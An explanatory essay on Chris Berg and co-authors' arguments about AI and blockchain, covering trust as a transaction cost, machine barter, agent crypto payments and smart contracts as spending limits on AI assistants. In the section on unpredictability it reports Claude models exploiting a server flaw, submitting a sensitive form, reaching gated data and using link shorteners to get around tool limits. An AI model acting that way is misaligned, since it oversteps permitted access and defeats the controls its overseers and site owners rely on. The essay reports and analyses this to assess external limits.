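# Chris Berg on AI and blockchain: trading agents, smart contracts and verification

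## How Berg came to treat AI and blockchain together

Chris Berg is a professor of economics at RMIT University in Melbourne, Australia, who writes on regulation, technological change and civil liberties. Berg co-founded the university's Blockchain Innovation Hub in 2017 and co-directed it through 2024, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' profile *Chris Berg*. Berg has written much of this work with others, mainly the economists Sinclair Davidson, Jason Potts and Darcy Allen. Berg, Davidson and Potts's *Understanding the Blockchain Economy* (2019) is about blockchains. Allen, Berg and Potts's *Institutional Acceleration* (2025) also covers AI, and argues that such technologies create new economic institutions when they combine. RMIT's profile *Chris Berg* also lists a 2026 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Classical Liberal Approach*.

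### What the technologies do

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep together without a central record-keeper. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by academic and industry researchers, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) compare it to a public bulletin board where users can add notices but nobody can remove them. The computers follow a common procedure to settle the order of the notices, so every reader sees the same record and nobody can spend the same money twice. The computers' operators earn fees for this work, and on some networks they lose a deposit if they cheat.

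Blockchain users transfer tokens, which are units on the ledger that can stand for money, an asset or a right. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that carries out agreed terms automatically once its conditions are met. For example, it might hold a buyer's payment until the seller's token arrives, then release both.

Blockchains have two weaknesses that matter for AI. Every computer that checks transactions repeats every calculation, which makes heavy computing on a blockchain very expensive. A smart contract also cannot read facts from outside the ledger, so it depends on an oracle, a source that supplies them. An oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate.

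A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply. An AI agent also takes actions for a user, such as sending email or making a payment.

### Trust as a cost

Berg, Davidson and Potts came to blockchains as institutional economists. In their field, an institution is a set of enforceable rules by which people coordinate, such as a firm, a market, money or contract law. In *Institutional Cryptoeconomics* (2017), an opinion piece for the news site CoinDesk, they called the blockchain an "institutional technology". They argued that it gives people a new way to cooperate, whereas steam power let people do what they already did faster and more cheaply. They called the study of the blockchain's consequences "institutional cryptoeconomics".

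The reasoning starts with Ronald Coase, who asked why firms exist if markets allocate resources so well. His answer was transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing terms, and checking and enforcing the deal. A firm that employs someone permanently does not incur those costs again for every job.

The economist Oliver Williamson, who won a Nobel prize in 2009, added that people cheat when they can, and called this opportunism. For example, a supplier might build a machine that makes parts for only one carmaker. The carmaker can then demand a lower price, because the supplier has nobody else to sell to. A supplier who foresees this will not build the machine, so the carmaker builds its own and grows. Berg and colleagues trace the large corporations of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to this problem.

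Keeping people honest is expensive inside the firm too. In a podcast interview with IEEE Blockchain, Potts said that the group had tried to estimate the cost of people checking other people's work, including accountants, regulators and much of management, and came to about a third of the economy. Potts called the figure "very back of the envelope", and it should probably be treated as only a rough estimate. Managers also decide what to do next, and a ledger doesn't make those decisions for them.

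People who trade with each other need records that both sides accept. Firms and governments have kept most of these records, but a blockchain can do so instead. If the network keeps the record and a smart contract enforces the promise, the parties have less need for a manager, an auditor or a registrar.

A house buyer wants to know that the seller owns the house and has not already sold it to somebody else. To settle this, a government office keeps a single land register, which the courts enforce. On a blockchain, the title would be a token. The seller would sign the transfer with a secret digital key, the network would reject any second sale, and a smart contract could swap title and payment at the same time. FST Media, a trade publication, lists land titles among the government registries that the technology could digitise, and quotes Potts as saying that blockchain "essentially replaces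 a lot of government functions with a new architecture".

The same example shows that, at least for land, a blockchain would still depend on the state it competes with. Under the Torrens system, which Australia uses, the entry in the state's register is what makes someone the owner. A token is only a claim until a law ties it to that entry. In *Mapping the Bounds for Integration of Blockchain Titles in a Torrens System*, Galloway, Cantatore and Parsons judged that proposals to issue fractions of land titles on a blockchain were technically feasible but did not explain how to connect the blockchain ledger to the official system. Enforcement also requires the state, because code cannot evict a squatter.

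Potts also acknowledges that a smart contract works well only where the parties can write down nearly everything that might happen. Financial instruments meet that condition, but jobs mostly don't, because no employment contract sets out what the employee will be doing next Wednesday. Smart contracts also add little among people who already know each other, because they can trust each other easily.

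In 2017 Berg and colleagues expected the eclipse of the big public company in "many, if not most, industries". *Capitalism after Satoshi* (Berg, Davidson and Potts, 2020) argued that much economic regulation exists to control the power of hierarchical organisations, so a technology that weakens those organisations also weakens the case for the regulation.

Michael Munger of Duke University reviewed the 2019 book for the Independent Institute's journal, *The Independent Review*, and called it worthy and very readable. Munger's main observation was that the book deals "(almost) exclusively" with trust, one of three categories of transaction cost in his scheme. Its predictions therefore depend on trust being the cost that most holds back profitable exchange. If it is, organisations will reshape themselves around whatever solves it, much as railways became modern corporations to cope with huge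 capital costs and far-flung operations. If the harder problem is finding the right partner or working out what to agree on, a better ledger changes much less. AI might do some of that searching, comparing and haggling, which gives an economist of trust a reason to take an interest in it.

### The supertransition

Berg and his two co-authors were already writing about machines in their 2019 book, which has a chapter on "the barter economy of the future", where software would swap assets directly. In 2023 the three argued in a working paper that generative AI needs blockchains to constrain it.

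*Institutional Acceleration* states the general theory. Allen, Berg and Potts group five technologies:

- artificial intelligence
- blockchain
- quantum computing, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers can
- cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data secret and proving where it came from
- low-earth orbit infrastructure, chiefly satellites that carry internet traffic

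The authors argue that these technologies change how people coordinate economic activity, whereas earlier technological revolutions changed how people organise things. They use "supertransition" for the economic change that comes from several such technologies combining into new institutions. In a 2024 speech in Jakarta, reported in RMIT's *We are on the cusp of a technology-driven 'supertransition'*, Darcy Allen gave the example of AI and blockchains together making "new types of autonomous economic agents" that act for a person using smart contracts and cryptocurrencies.

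That example also explains why Berg and his co-authors want the two technologies studied together. An AI system that has no means of paying can only give advice, and a smart contract goes unused if nobody has time to draft or monitor it. Someone who studied each alone would see better advice and better contracts, but would miss that the two together can trade.

Written out as premises, the thesis runs roughly like this:

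1. The institutions an economy can support depend on what it costs people to coordinate.
2. Each of the five technologies lowers some part of that cost.
3. All five are arriving at about the same time.
4. They are complements, so each makes the others more useful for building institutions.

Berg and his co-authors conclude from these premises that institutional change will speed up and that the economy will become more open, complex and global. The first premise is ordinary institutional economics, and the third is an observation about dates. The second is easier to accept for AI and blockchain than for quantum computing. The conclusion depends most on the fourth premise, that the technologies are complements. Two technologies are complements when more of one raises the value of the other, which does not follow from their appearing in the same decade.

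### Complements, or only contemporaries?

An obvious objection to combining AI and blockchains is that they have opposite effects on who holds control. The blogger arcove, in *Cores and Seams*, quotes the investor Peter Thiel: "Crypto is decentralizing, AI is centralizing." Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Counterweights and Complementarities*. A leading model takes so much data and computing power that only a few companies, all of them already big, can pay for it. Even GPT-4, a 2023 model, reportedly cost more than $100 million to train. A blockchain, by design, spreads control over a network of users. Calling the combination "more open" therefore looks like a guess about which effect will be stronger.

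arcove recasts the doubt in Coase's terms, which makes it sharper for economists of Berg's school. A firm grows until managing one more person costs more than hiring outside. Blockchains lower the cost of dealing with outsiders, so they shrink firms. AI lowers that cost as well, but it also makes a large organisation cheaper to run, since software can do a middle manager's work at any scale. The net effect could go either way. The internet cut both costs, and the result was superstar firms and one-person businesses at once, with the middle hollowed out. Inside a giant firm, where people follow orders and do not negotiate, nobody has much use for a neutral ledger. Hence arcove's verdict that crypto needs AI while it is unclear whether AI needs crypto.

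The fourth premise can still hold despite these opposite tendencies, just as a car is worth more with both an engine and brakes. Li and colleagues make a similar argument that because AI concentrates data and computing power, a technology that lets people own and govern them jointly becomes more valuable. They also concede that using a blockchain does not guarantee decentralisation, which depends on design and governance. The results people have got from building the two together therefore matter.

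Attempts to combine AI and blockchain have a poor record so far. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) compares ten projects that issue tokens for AI services, including Render, which rents out graphics processors, and SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI models. In nine of the ten, the AI work happens wholly or mainly off the blockchain, mostly because repeating every calculation across a network is expensive. The exception, Cortex, runs models on its own chain and has seen limited adoption. The others use the blockchain for payments, listings and votes, so a customer can confirm that the payment went through but not that the provider ran the promised model. Escrow and reputation scores help but do not guarantee a correct result, and a customer who wanted certainty would often have to run the computation again.

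Mafrur concludes that many of these platforms copy centralised services and add a token, and that some risk being mainly vehicles for speculation. AI-themed tokens gained as much as 41% within two weeks of ChatGPT's launch, which suggests that buyers were responding to the AI theme. In *Where AI meets blockchain*, an analysis for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, Wu (2026) estimates that AI and computing tokens still make up only about 1–2% of the crypto market by value, though they are the fastest-growing category of token.

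Berg's framework suggests a partial answer to the complaint that the AI runs outside the blockchain, though this is an inference and not an argument that Berg and his co-authors make about these tokens. People use institutions to deal with one another, not to produce goods. A land register, for example, is useful even though it builds no houses. By the same reasoning, a blockchain need not run the AI itself. This does not answer the more serious complaint that a buyer cannot tell whether the seller ran the right model. That buyer is exposed to opportunism in exactly Williamson's sense, which the ledger was supposed to remove.

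In the survey that supplied the bulletin-board comparison, Sarah Allen (not Berg's co-author Darcy Allen) and her co-authors judge that AI and crypto are "still in the very early stages of meaningful integration". Most of them belong to the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), which Crypto Valley Journal's *The synergy between AI and blockchain is overstated* (2026) describes as a consortium of thirteen universities founded in 2015. Several work for blockchain companies and the consortium takes industry money, so hostility to crypto does not explain their caution.

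Allen and colleagues do find a real complementarity, and they state it precisely. AI turns a loosely expressed wish into a program. A "trusted computer", their term for a system that can prove what it ran, then certifies that

Output = Program(Input).

Someone who asks an LLM a medical question sees only the output. The operator may have swapped in a different model, or a thief may have altered the reply to ask for money. The certificate rules out both, but it does not show that the answer is good, because a bad model gives bad answers even when the operator runs it faithfully. Ari Juels, who co-edited the survey, described AI as a "soft" technology in an announcement from the University of Bern's CRYPTO group (2026), and warned that "combining the two naively can be like soldering Jell-O".

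But a blockchain is only one kind of trusted computer, and it is poorly suited to running AI models. The survey's other two kinds are hardware that seals a computation off from the machine's operator, and cryptographic proofs that a computation ran correctly. Neither needs a decentralised network. Nvidia's sealed hardware adds less than 7% overhead when it runs a model with 8 billion parameters, and almost none with 70 billion. So the survey's evidence supports pairing AI with cryptography and secure hardware more than with blockchains. This is consistent with the supertransition thesis, since Allen, Berg and Potts list cryptography as a technology in its own right, but it gives less support to the narrower claim about AI and blockchain.

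The case for AI helping blockchains is stronger than the case for blockchains helping AI. Blockchains are hard to use, and AI can help people draft smart contracts, search them for flaws and spot fraud, though the detection methods work best in controlled settings with plenty of training data. Allen and colleagues dispute several popular claims about what blockchains can do for AI. Decentralised networks rent out graphics processors cheaply, but slow connections between machines may cancel the saving on a very large training job. A community can vote on how a model should behave without any blockchain. A ledger entry about a model's training data does not show how the model will act. The distinctive feature of a blockchain is a record that nobody can secretly alter, on a system from which no single party can exclude a user.

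In *Blockchain Technology as Economic Infrastructure* (2019), Berg, Davidson and Potts revisited the electronic markets hypothesis, an old forecast that information technology would move business out of firms and into markets. They argued that blockchains provide the infrastructure to realise it, because they economise on trust. Extending this argument to AI, which is again an inference, gives Berg and his co-authors a reply on centralisation. If search and negotiation became easier but trust did not, large platforms would benefit, since people fall back on a company they know. With a ledger that no company owns, agents from rival AI companies could deal with each other directly. Concentration among the makers of AI would then make neutral records more valuable, because few users would want one of those makers to keep them.

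The reply is coherent, but it depends on the assumption Munger identified, that trust is what exchange most lacks. It fails if people are content to let a bank or an AI company keep the record, as most already do with their payments. Allen and colleagues ask the crypto industry for figures that would help settle the matter. They want it to measure the benefits over centralised payment systems when agents make the payments, not just demonstrate that such payments are possible.

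## AI agents that trade with cryptocurrency

In their 2018 essay "Beyond money", Berg, Davidson and Potts went further than the idea of agents that pay in crypto, arguing that machines could trade assets directly for other assets. They used the term "hyperbarter" for rapid, direct exchange that machines arrange without pricing the assets in a single form of money.

The idea returns in *Money, dequity, and the barter economy of the future* (2019), chapter 5 of a book by Berg and colleagues. The chapter examines whether cryptocurrencies are money, and describes money as "dequity" because it has features of both debt and equity. It then considers how money might evolve in a world with many cryptocurrencies, where technologies such as AI make barter cheap. A CoinDesk column, *How Crypto Becomes Money* (2021), offered a similar theory of a "universal digital barter system".

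### The case for machine barter

People use money largely because barter takes too much searching. A baker who wants shoes has to find a shoemaker who wants bread, a match economists call a double coincidence of wants. With money, the baker can sell bread to anyone who wants it and buy shoes from anyone who makes them.

In hyperbarter, software would match traders using data on what everyone holds and wants. Many assets could become tokens, and an owner can often send a small fraction of one. Someone could then keep all their savings in shares, and an agent would trade a small part of them for groceries at the till. Nobody would need to keep a cash balance, which loses value when prices rise.

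Money also reduces the number of prices. In a market with 100 goods and no money, every pair of goods needs its own exchange rate, which makes 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 rates. If one of the goods serves as money, the market needs only 99 prices, one for each of the other goods. For n goods, money cuts the number from n(n − 1)/2 to n − 1, so with 10,000 goods it falls from about 50 million to 9,999. A computer could keep track of 50 million rates, which is too many for shoppers.

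The computer could also calculate 4,851 of the rates from the other 99, if those 99 are well chosen. For example, if an apple trades for two eggs and an egg for three nails, an apple should trade for six nails, because otherwise somebody could profit by trading in a circle. But a program that does this is measuring everything in one good, which is one of the functions of money.

Software can also find trades that people would probably miss. In this made-up example, no two of the traders can do business with each other:

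| Trader | Has | Wants |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | a concert ticket | a week's bicycle hire |
| Ben | a week's bicycle hire | cloud storage |
| Chloe | cloud storage | a concert ticket |

All three get what they want if Ana's ticket goes to Chloe, Chloe's storage goes to Ben and Ben's bicycle hire goes to Ana. Among 100 traders there are 323,400 possible loops of three, far too many to check by asking around, but a computer can check them quickly. If all three items were tokens, a smart contract could make the three transfers at the same time.

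Programs of this kind already exist. Chaussavoine's *Electronic barter market* describes openBarter, a database extension that finds loops of more than two traders and completes each loop as a single transaction, without any monetary standard. Hospitals use similar software for kidneys, which almost every country forbids people to sell. A patient whose relative is a willing donor but a poor match can swap donors with another patient in the same position, and the software looks for loops of such swaps.

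### Paying with crypto, or doing without money

Hyperbarter is the forecast that AI agents will need no common money, which is more ambitious than the forecast that they will pay with crypto. An agent paying for data with a dollar stablecoin, a token designed to stay worth one US dollar, would be evidence for the forecast about crypto but not for hyperbarter. Two agents that swapped shares for cloud storage through a stockbroker's database would be bartering without crypto.

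The second claim also has a weak and a strong version. Money has three textbook functions: people pay with it, save in it and quote prices in it. In the weak version, people stop paying with money and saving in it but still measure value in dollars. The agent that trades shares for groceries would look up the dollar value of both. In the strong version, people stop measuring value in dollars too. Berg and his co-authors' term "hyperbarter" covers the strong version, since it describes trade in which prices aren't based on any single money. The strong version is also much harder to believe, because measuring everything in one unit is convenient even for a computer.

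### What cheap search leaves unsolved

The premise about search is the most secure, since computers are good at matching. But matching can only find trades that exist. Suppose 100 traders each hold one unique item, and each wants one of the other 99, chosen at random. On average, about one trader could make a direct swap. Allowing barter loops of any length would raise that to about 12. But about 63 of the items would be wanted by at least one trader, so up to 63 could change hands if the buyers had money. Money allows more trades because a chain of sales, unlike a barter loop, doesn't have to return to the trader who started it.

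The example understates how well barter could work, because real people own many things and would accept many others. Loops become common if most traders will take a few popular tokens that they can easily pass on. But a token that people accept because they can pass it on is already working as money. The economist Carl Menger explained the origin of money this way in the nineteenth century, and his explanation doesn't require the traders to be human. Easy search might therefore lead to several competing moneys more readily than to an economy without money.

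Evidence from people who had chosen barter suggests the same thing. In *What is Money?*, Wong studied a large barter community in Toronto that at first banned cash. The platform later introduced a digital token that members could send each other and redeem at certain local shops. A large increase in the supply of tokens raised the number of transactions by 70%, and the rise persisted. When the shops suddenly stopped redeeming tokens, both token trades and barter fell. The result shows how much trade a barter market can miss, but it doesn't settle what agents would do, because the members' search costs were higher than a machine's would be.

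Barter also works badly when the two sides want things at different times. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes two AI assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for different users. One gives way in return for a currency made for agents, which it can spend later on a request its user cares about more. Under pure barter, the assistant that got the booking would need to have something the other wanted at that moment. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a separate currency could partly shield the wider economy from a crash among fast-trading agents, but that it would still have to connect with ordinary money because agents will also deal with people and traditional businesses.

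Traders must also agree on value. The kidney swap avoids this problem because each patient gives one kidney and gets one. Most goods come in quantities, so somebody has to decide how many gigabytes a concert ticket is worth and revise that figure as conditions change. Language models have rarely done this unprompted. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 LLM agents in charge of a simulated town based on the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents earned wages, ran businesses and set prices for up to 26 simulated weeks.

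When Regmi and colleagues multiplied tourist demand by 12, business revenue rose 4.62 times, but the agents repriced only 0.3% of 3,981 menu items and wages hardly changed. The agents also responded little when the researchers gave 20 of them 5,000 rupees each. Those agents still held 96.7% of the money at the end of the period measured. Replacing the underlying model changed every outcome measured, so a better model, or ordinary pricing software, might do better. Hyperbarter would still be harder for agents than this task, because here they had a common money and only one price to set for each item.

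Perhaps the best argument for hyperbarter concerns trust. In economic theory, people need money when three problems occur together: direct swaps miss many worthwhile trades, people break promises, and nobody has complete records of who kept theirs. Smart contracts help enforce promises and a shared ledger helps keep records, which fits the RMIT group's earlier writing on blockchains. If both worked perfectly, the baker could hand over bread today and rely on the community to repay the favour later. But the ledger would have to track what everyone has given and received, and that running total looks much like a bank balance.

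Tax gives people another reason to hold money. In *Moneylike* (2022), Doctorow explains that a government creates demand for its currency by requiring people to pay their taxes in it. Tax also complicates swaps, because the US and Australian tax offices generally treat an exchange of one crypto asset for another as a sale, and the trader has to work out the gain in dollars. Likewise, if an agent pays for groceries with some of its owner's shares, the owner has sold those shares. An agent could easily do the bookkeeping for thousands of such sales, but it would do it in dollars. Unless the law changes, only the weak version of hyperbarter is practical.

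### An experiment on whether agents need money

The most direct test so far is in *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, by the writer Rohit Krishnan and the economist Alex Imas. They gave each LLM agent in a group its own good and assigned it a different one to acquire. The agents traded over several rounds, with one action each per round, and an agent succeeded if it ended up with its assigned good.

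Barter worked in very small groups. With 8 to 12 agents, the success rate had already fallen below 50%. Krishnan and Imas then tried three other arrangements:

- A central planner helped slightly.
- Letting agents issue IOUs produced some trades, but it didn't work reliably or scale. The IOUs never began to circulate as money, even though the models could explain in conversation why that would be sensible.
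- An exchange where agents made bids and offers in a common money had a 100% success rate. The work grew only in proportion to the number of agents, and with eight agents the exchange received 23 messages and sent 23.

This counts against the claim that agents need no common money, but it has no bearing on whether that money should be crypto. Krishnan and Imas use "money" to mean any shared medium of exchange with a hub for clearing trades, and a bank could run one as well as a blockchain could.

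The result is weaker evidence against hyperbarter than it looks, though. If each agent held a single unit of its good, the exchange's perfect score means that every good had exactly one taker, so there must have been barter loops that satisfied everybody. A short program could have found them by starting with any agent, going to whoever held the good it wanted, and repeating this until it came back to the start. With eight agents, that takes eight steps. So the experiment shows that language models are bad at finding barter loops by negotiating, but Berg and his co-authors only need some kind of software to be able to find them.

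The eight-agent run also simplified the exchange by keeping its prices fixed, so the agents did not have to discover what anything was worth. Krishnan and Imas note that a real exchange would face shortages of liquidity and other friction. They conclude that an economy of agents needs deliberately designed institutions, such as identity, reputation, payment systems and marketplaces. Berg's school would agree that such institutions are needed, but the two sides differ on whether they must include a common money.

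### How agents pay in 2026

Agents now pay with crypto, most visibly through x402, a protocol for paying per web request. It is named after HTTP status code 402, which the web's early designers reserved for payments but developers never fully implemented. An agent requests data from a website, and the site sends back the token it accepts, the amount and the address to pay. The agent repeats the request with a payment or proof of payment attached, and the site checks it and sends the data. The agent does not need to open an account or fill in a checkout page.

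Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) explain why cards are poorly suited to this kind of purchase in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents. Card networks have adapted to agents, and Mastercard Agent Pay lets an agent spend within limits its user sets, but the network still authorises each purchase separately. This is slow and costly when an agent makes hundreds of tiny payments to services it has never used before. Some blockchain systems record many small payments off the ledger and settle the total later in one transaction. A card company could also combine payments this way, so blockchain's more distinctive advantage is probably that two agents can pay each other without sharing a bank, a card network or a prior agreement.

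These payments are mostly in stablecoins. In *Where AI meets blockchain*, Wu explains that agents need predictable prices, which more volatile tokens cannot offer. Wu also reports an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute gave 36 language models open-ended decisions about money in 9,000 scenarios, without suggesting a currency. For payments, 53% chose stablecoins, while 79% chose Bitcoin as a long-term store of value. These hypothetical choices may only reflect the models' training data, but they favoured using two kinds of money rather than none.

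Stablecoin payments are evidence for the first claim, that agents will pay with crypto, but if anything they are evidence against barter. A seller who uses x402 names one token and one amount, and when the token is a dollar stablecoin, that is a price in dollars.

Agents are not yet very good at spending even this familiar money. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, had 12 models buy information through x402 using USDC, a dollar stablecoin. The test had 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 research questions with live data. Three models passed 79 of the 80 payment tasks without a payment or budget error, but nine fell for a seller's trap at least once. Repeat charges and quotes above the list price made up 79% of those incidents. Chen and colleagues estimated that waste ranged from $21.0 per $100 spent for Claude Fable 5.2 to $70.8 for GPT-6 Luna. This strict measure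 includes the cost of running the model and counts a failed payment task as a total loss. Overcharging would probably be harder to notice in a barter market with thousands of exchange rates, where an agent couldn't simply check a dollar quote against a dollar price list.

In *There's a strong case for AI and crypto* (March 2026), Roberts cited Bloomberg's assessment that agents' stablecoin purchases were "barely a blip" in a global e-commerce market of nearly $7 trillion a year. Stripe, Circle and Coinbase, which stand to gain if such payments catch on, were all promoting them. Roberts pointed out that online shopping was also insignificant in 1995, and expected agents to use both cards and blockchains for now, partly because crypto companies and Visa increasingly work together.

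Consumer agents may have less need for crypto. Capelouto reported in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (2026) that OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and that they connect to Slack and Microsoft Teams. Parvez notes in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (2026) that Dots and Meta's rival agent, Muse, can both get access to a user's emails, logins and calendar. An agent that can log in to a shop can presumably use the card saved there, so its owner has little reason to give it a crypto wallet.

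Agents can also trade with each other for ordinary money. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experiment with a small marketplace, AI agents represented both the buyers and the sellers. They completed dozens of deals for real money, worth thousands of dollars in total, according to Roya News' *AI systems acting as agents successfully complete real financial transactions among themselves* (2026). Agents' need to pay is therefore not enough to make the case for crypto, which is strongest where payments are tiny and frequent and the two sides share no account or payment company.

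## Smart contracts as limits on what AI may do

An AI agent with access to money can waste it or send it to a thief. To reduce this risk, Berg, Davidson and Potts proposed in their 2023 working paper *Institutions to constrain chaotic robots: why generative AI needs blockchain* that an LLM act through a smart contract, which would carry out the actions its users had allowed and block the rest.

### The "chaotic robots" argument

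As Future Campus' *Blockchain offers opportunity to contain ‘chaotic robots’* summarises it, the argument goes like this:

1. An LLM could do a lot of routine office work if people let it act for them, for example by handling their email.
2. LLMs are too unpredictable for that. They improvise, make things up and sometimes do something other than what the user meant.
3. Users can write code that specifies what an LLM may and may not do.
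4. A blockchain stops anyone from tampering with those rules, and each group of users can have its own blockchain.
5. A regulator could set limits instead, but a regulator has discretion, and the point of a blockchain is to avoid depending on anyone's discretion.

Berg and his co-authors conclude that people should wrap LLMs in smart contracts. They expect this to be the "killer app" for smart contracts as well, since AI would create value by automating tasks and the blockchain would supply the trust.

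The proposal doesn't require anyone to understand or fix the model first, just as a shop can lock its cash drawer without knowing what its cashier is thinking.

### Whether LLMs are still too unpredictable

Models have improved enormously since 2023, but people also give them much more access. Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes unintended actions by the company's Claude models on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. It also reached data that required a fee or an access token (a kind of digital pass), and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

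Anthropic found that these cases had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less severe than the security incidents it reported in July and September. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

The report supports the claim that people can't yet leave an LLM to act unsupervised, but it suggests a somewhat different reason. "Chaotic" describes a machine with erratic outputs, whereas an agent that uses a link shortener to get past a limit is behaving more like someone taking a shortcut around a rule. Rules in code handle erratic mistakes well, because a random error seldom falls into a gap in the rules, but they are less effective against an agent that tries another route whenever one is closed. Limits outside the model are therefore more necessary than the 2023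 argument implied, and a limit that covers only some routes is less useful.

### A $200 spending limit

Suppose a café owner has an AI assistant that orders supplies and pays for them. The owner wants it to pay only approved suppliers, and no more than $200 a day in total.

The owner puts some stablecoins into a smart contract, along with a list of the suppliers' blockchain addresses. The assistant gets a digital key that lets it request payments from the contract and do nothing else. The owner keeps a second key, which can change the list or the limit. Each time the assistant requests a payment, the contract checks two conditions:

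- the payee is on the list
- amount already spent today + amount requested ≤ $200

If both hold, the contract pays the supplier and updates the day's total. Suppose the assistant has already paid the flour mill $140. A request to pay the dairy $75 fails, because that would bring the total to $215. A request for $60 succeeds and uses up the day's allowance. A request to pay a stranger $5 fails whatever the total is.

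This is the best part of the case for smart contracts, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the model. If the assistant goes completely wrong, the contract can pay out at most $200 for each day the owner takes to notice, or $1,400 in a week. A better model would make such a loss less likely, but it couldn't guarantee a ceiling. The list also protects against a common fraud, in which someone emails to say that a supplier has changed its bank account. The assistant might try to pay the new account, but the contract would block the payment.

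Now suppose the mill sends a $90 invoice for flour that it never delivered. The mill is on the list and $90 is within the limit, so the contract pays. The owner could add more checks, but each one needs more information:

| What the owner wants to check | What the contract needs |
|---|---|
| The mill is an approved supplier | The list it already holds |
| The payment is within today's limit | The running total it already holds |
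| The invoice came from the mill | The mill's digital signature |
| The café ordered the flour | A record of the order on the blockchain |
| The flour arrived | An oracle, such as the courier's delivery scanner |
| The flour was good enough to use | Somebody's judgement |

The contract can't detect whether the flour has reached the kitchen, so it has to rely on an oracle's report. If the courier scans the box and leaves it in the wrong street, the mill still gets paid. The owner could require matching reports from the courier and a member of staff, which would make cheating harder but would still mean trusting people. An LLM could also serve as the oracle by comparing the invoice with photos of the delivery. It would probably catch many bad invoices, but the owner would again be relying on an LLM's judgement.

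The other problem is that the owner can't think of everything in advance, and better oracles would not solve it. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every possible situation, and almost all contracts are incomplete. Suppose the café's fridge fails on a Saturday, and the only available repairer charges $350 and isn't on the list. A sensible assistant would pay, but the contract would block the payment. Rules can also allow too much. If each day's allowance resets at midnight, the assistant can spend $200 at 11.59 pm and another $200 two minutes later. A rolling 24-hour limit would prevent this, but the owner would have to think of it beforehand.

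When an ordinary contract is incomplete, the parties renegotiate or ask a court to decide. The café owner can use the second key to lift the limit and pay for the fridge. That is sensible, but it relies on discretion, which the code was supposed to avoid. Berg and his co-authors could reply that the user now has this discretion rather than an official. People who distrust regulators would gain from that, though less than they would from removing discretion altogether.

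The gaps are also larger for LLMs than for most software, because people want LLMs for work they can't reduce to rules. Ordinary programs already do the rest. Such work resembles the jobs Potts considered a poor fit for smart contracts. A smart contract can therefore limit what the assistant does, but most of the choices that make the assistant useful or harmful fall within those limits.

### Ways around the contract

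The contract controls only the money inside it. An assistant with access to the café's email could order fifty sacks of flour on credit, and the café would owe the mill even though the contract had paid nothing. If an online shop has the owner's card on file, the assistant could charge purchases to it. It could also send the dairy an insulting email, which involves no payment.

In principle, a smart contract could approve emails too. But the email program would have to be set up to send nothing without the contract's approval, and the blockchain can't enforce that. This matters because Claude, acting on real websites, got around a fee. A spending limit would not have stopped it, since avoiding a fee involves no spending.

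Complete mediation is a computer security principle that requires every action to pass through a check. To achieve this, the café owner would have to delete the saved card, withhold the bank login and restrict what the assistant can do by email. These are ordinary access permissions, and the smart contract works only if they already block every other way to spend.

Once the owner has set up those permissions, it isn't obvious what the blockchain adds. A bank could issue the assistant a card that works only at approved suppliers and has a limit of $200 a day. The bank's computer would make the same two checks as the smart contract. The bank couldn't tell whether the flour had arrived either, but the owner could dispute the charge afterwards.

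The remaining difference is that nobody can tamper with the blockchain's rules. This is a small advantage for a café with one owner, because the bank has little reason to raise the limit secretly. It is more likely that a thief or the assistant itself will get hold of the owner's credentials. A blockchain offers no special protection against that, since anyone with the owner's key can change the list and the limit.

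### When nobody trusts the operator

The best argument for using a blockchain is that it helps when several parties depend on the rules and don't trust whoever runs the system. For example, ten cafés might pool their money and share a purchasing assistant run by a software company that also earns a commission from the mill. If the company keeps the spending limits in its own database, it can raise them, and the cafés might find out only when the bills arrive.

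With a smart contract, the cafés could require six of their ten signatures for any change. Each café could read the rules and check the balance without asking the company. The mill could also see that the money was there and what would release it. The limit would then be a promise that the cafés and the company make to each other, and a blockchain would make it hard for either side to break that promise unnoticed. The risk of such a breach is the problem of opportunism, which first led Berg's group to blockchains.

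The cafés could also hire a bank or a law firm to hold the money, which would probably be simpler for most of them. A blockchain has a clearer advantage when the parties can't agree on who should hold the money, or when the payments are too small to justify a holder's fee, as they often are between agents. So the reply supports using smart contracts for some groups of strangers, but not the paper's broader claim that generative AI needs blockchain.

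### Robot rules on Ethereum

In 2024 the robotics company OpenMind put part of this idea into practice. Four LLMs controlled a robot by sending each other messages in ordinary language. OpenMind wrote the robot's rules of behaviour in plain English and stored them on Ethereum, a public blockchain that runs smart contracts.

The robot behaved in surprisingly rich ways and did well at different tasks, even though it combined its sensor data only once a second and its models exchanged only about 40 bits per second. People could also follow its reasoning by reading the messages. These results concern controlling robots with language models and don't depend on where the rules are stored, so the robot should behave the same way if it reads the same rules from an ordinary file.

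Ethereum let outsiders read the rules and be confident that nobody had secretly changed them, which could matter to someone who shares a hospital corridor with a robot and doesn't trust its manufacturer. But OpenMind's system lacked the enforcement by code that Berg and his co-authors wanted along with tamper-proof rules. Its rules were text for LLMs to read, and an LLM can misread or disregard text wherever it comes from. In the café example, by contrast, the contract itself blocks a payment that breaks the limit.

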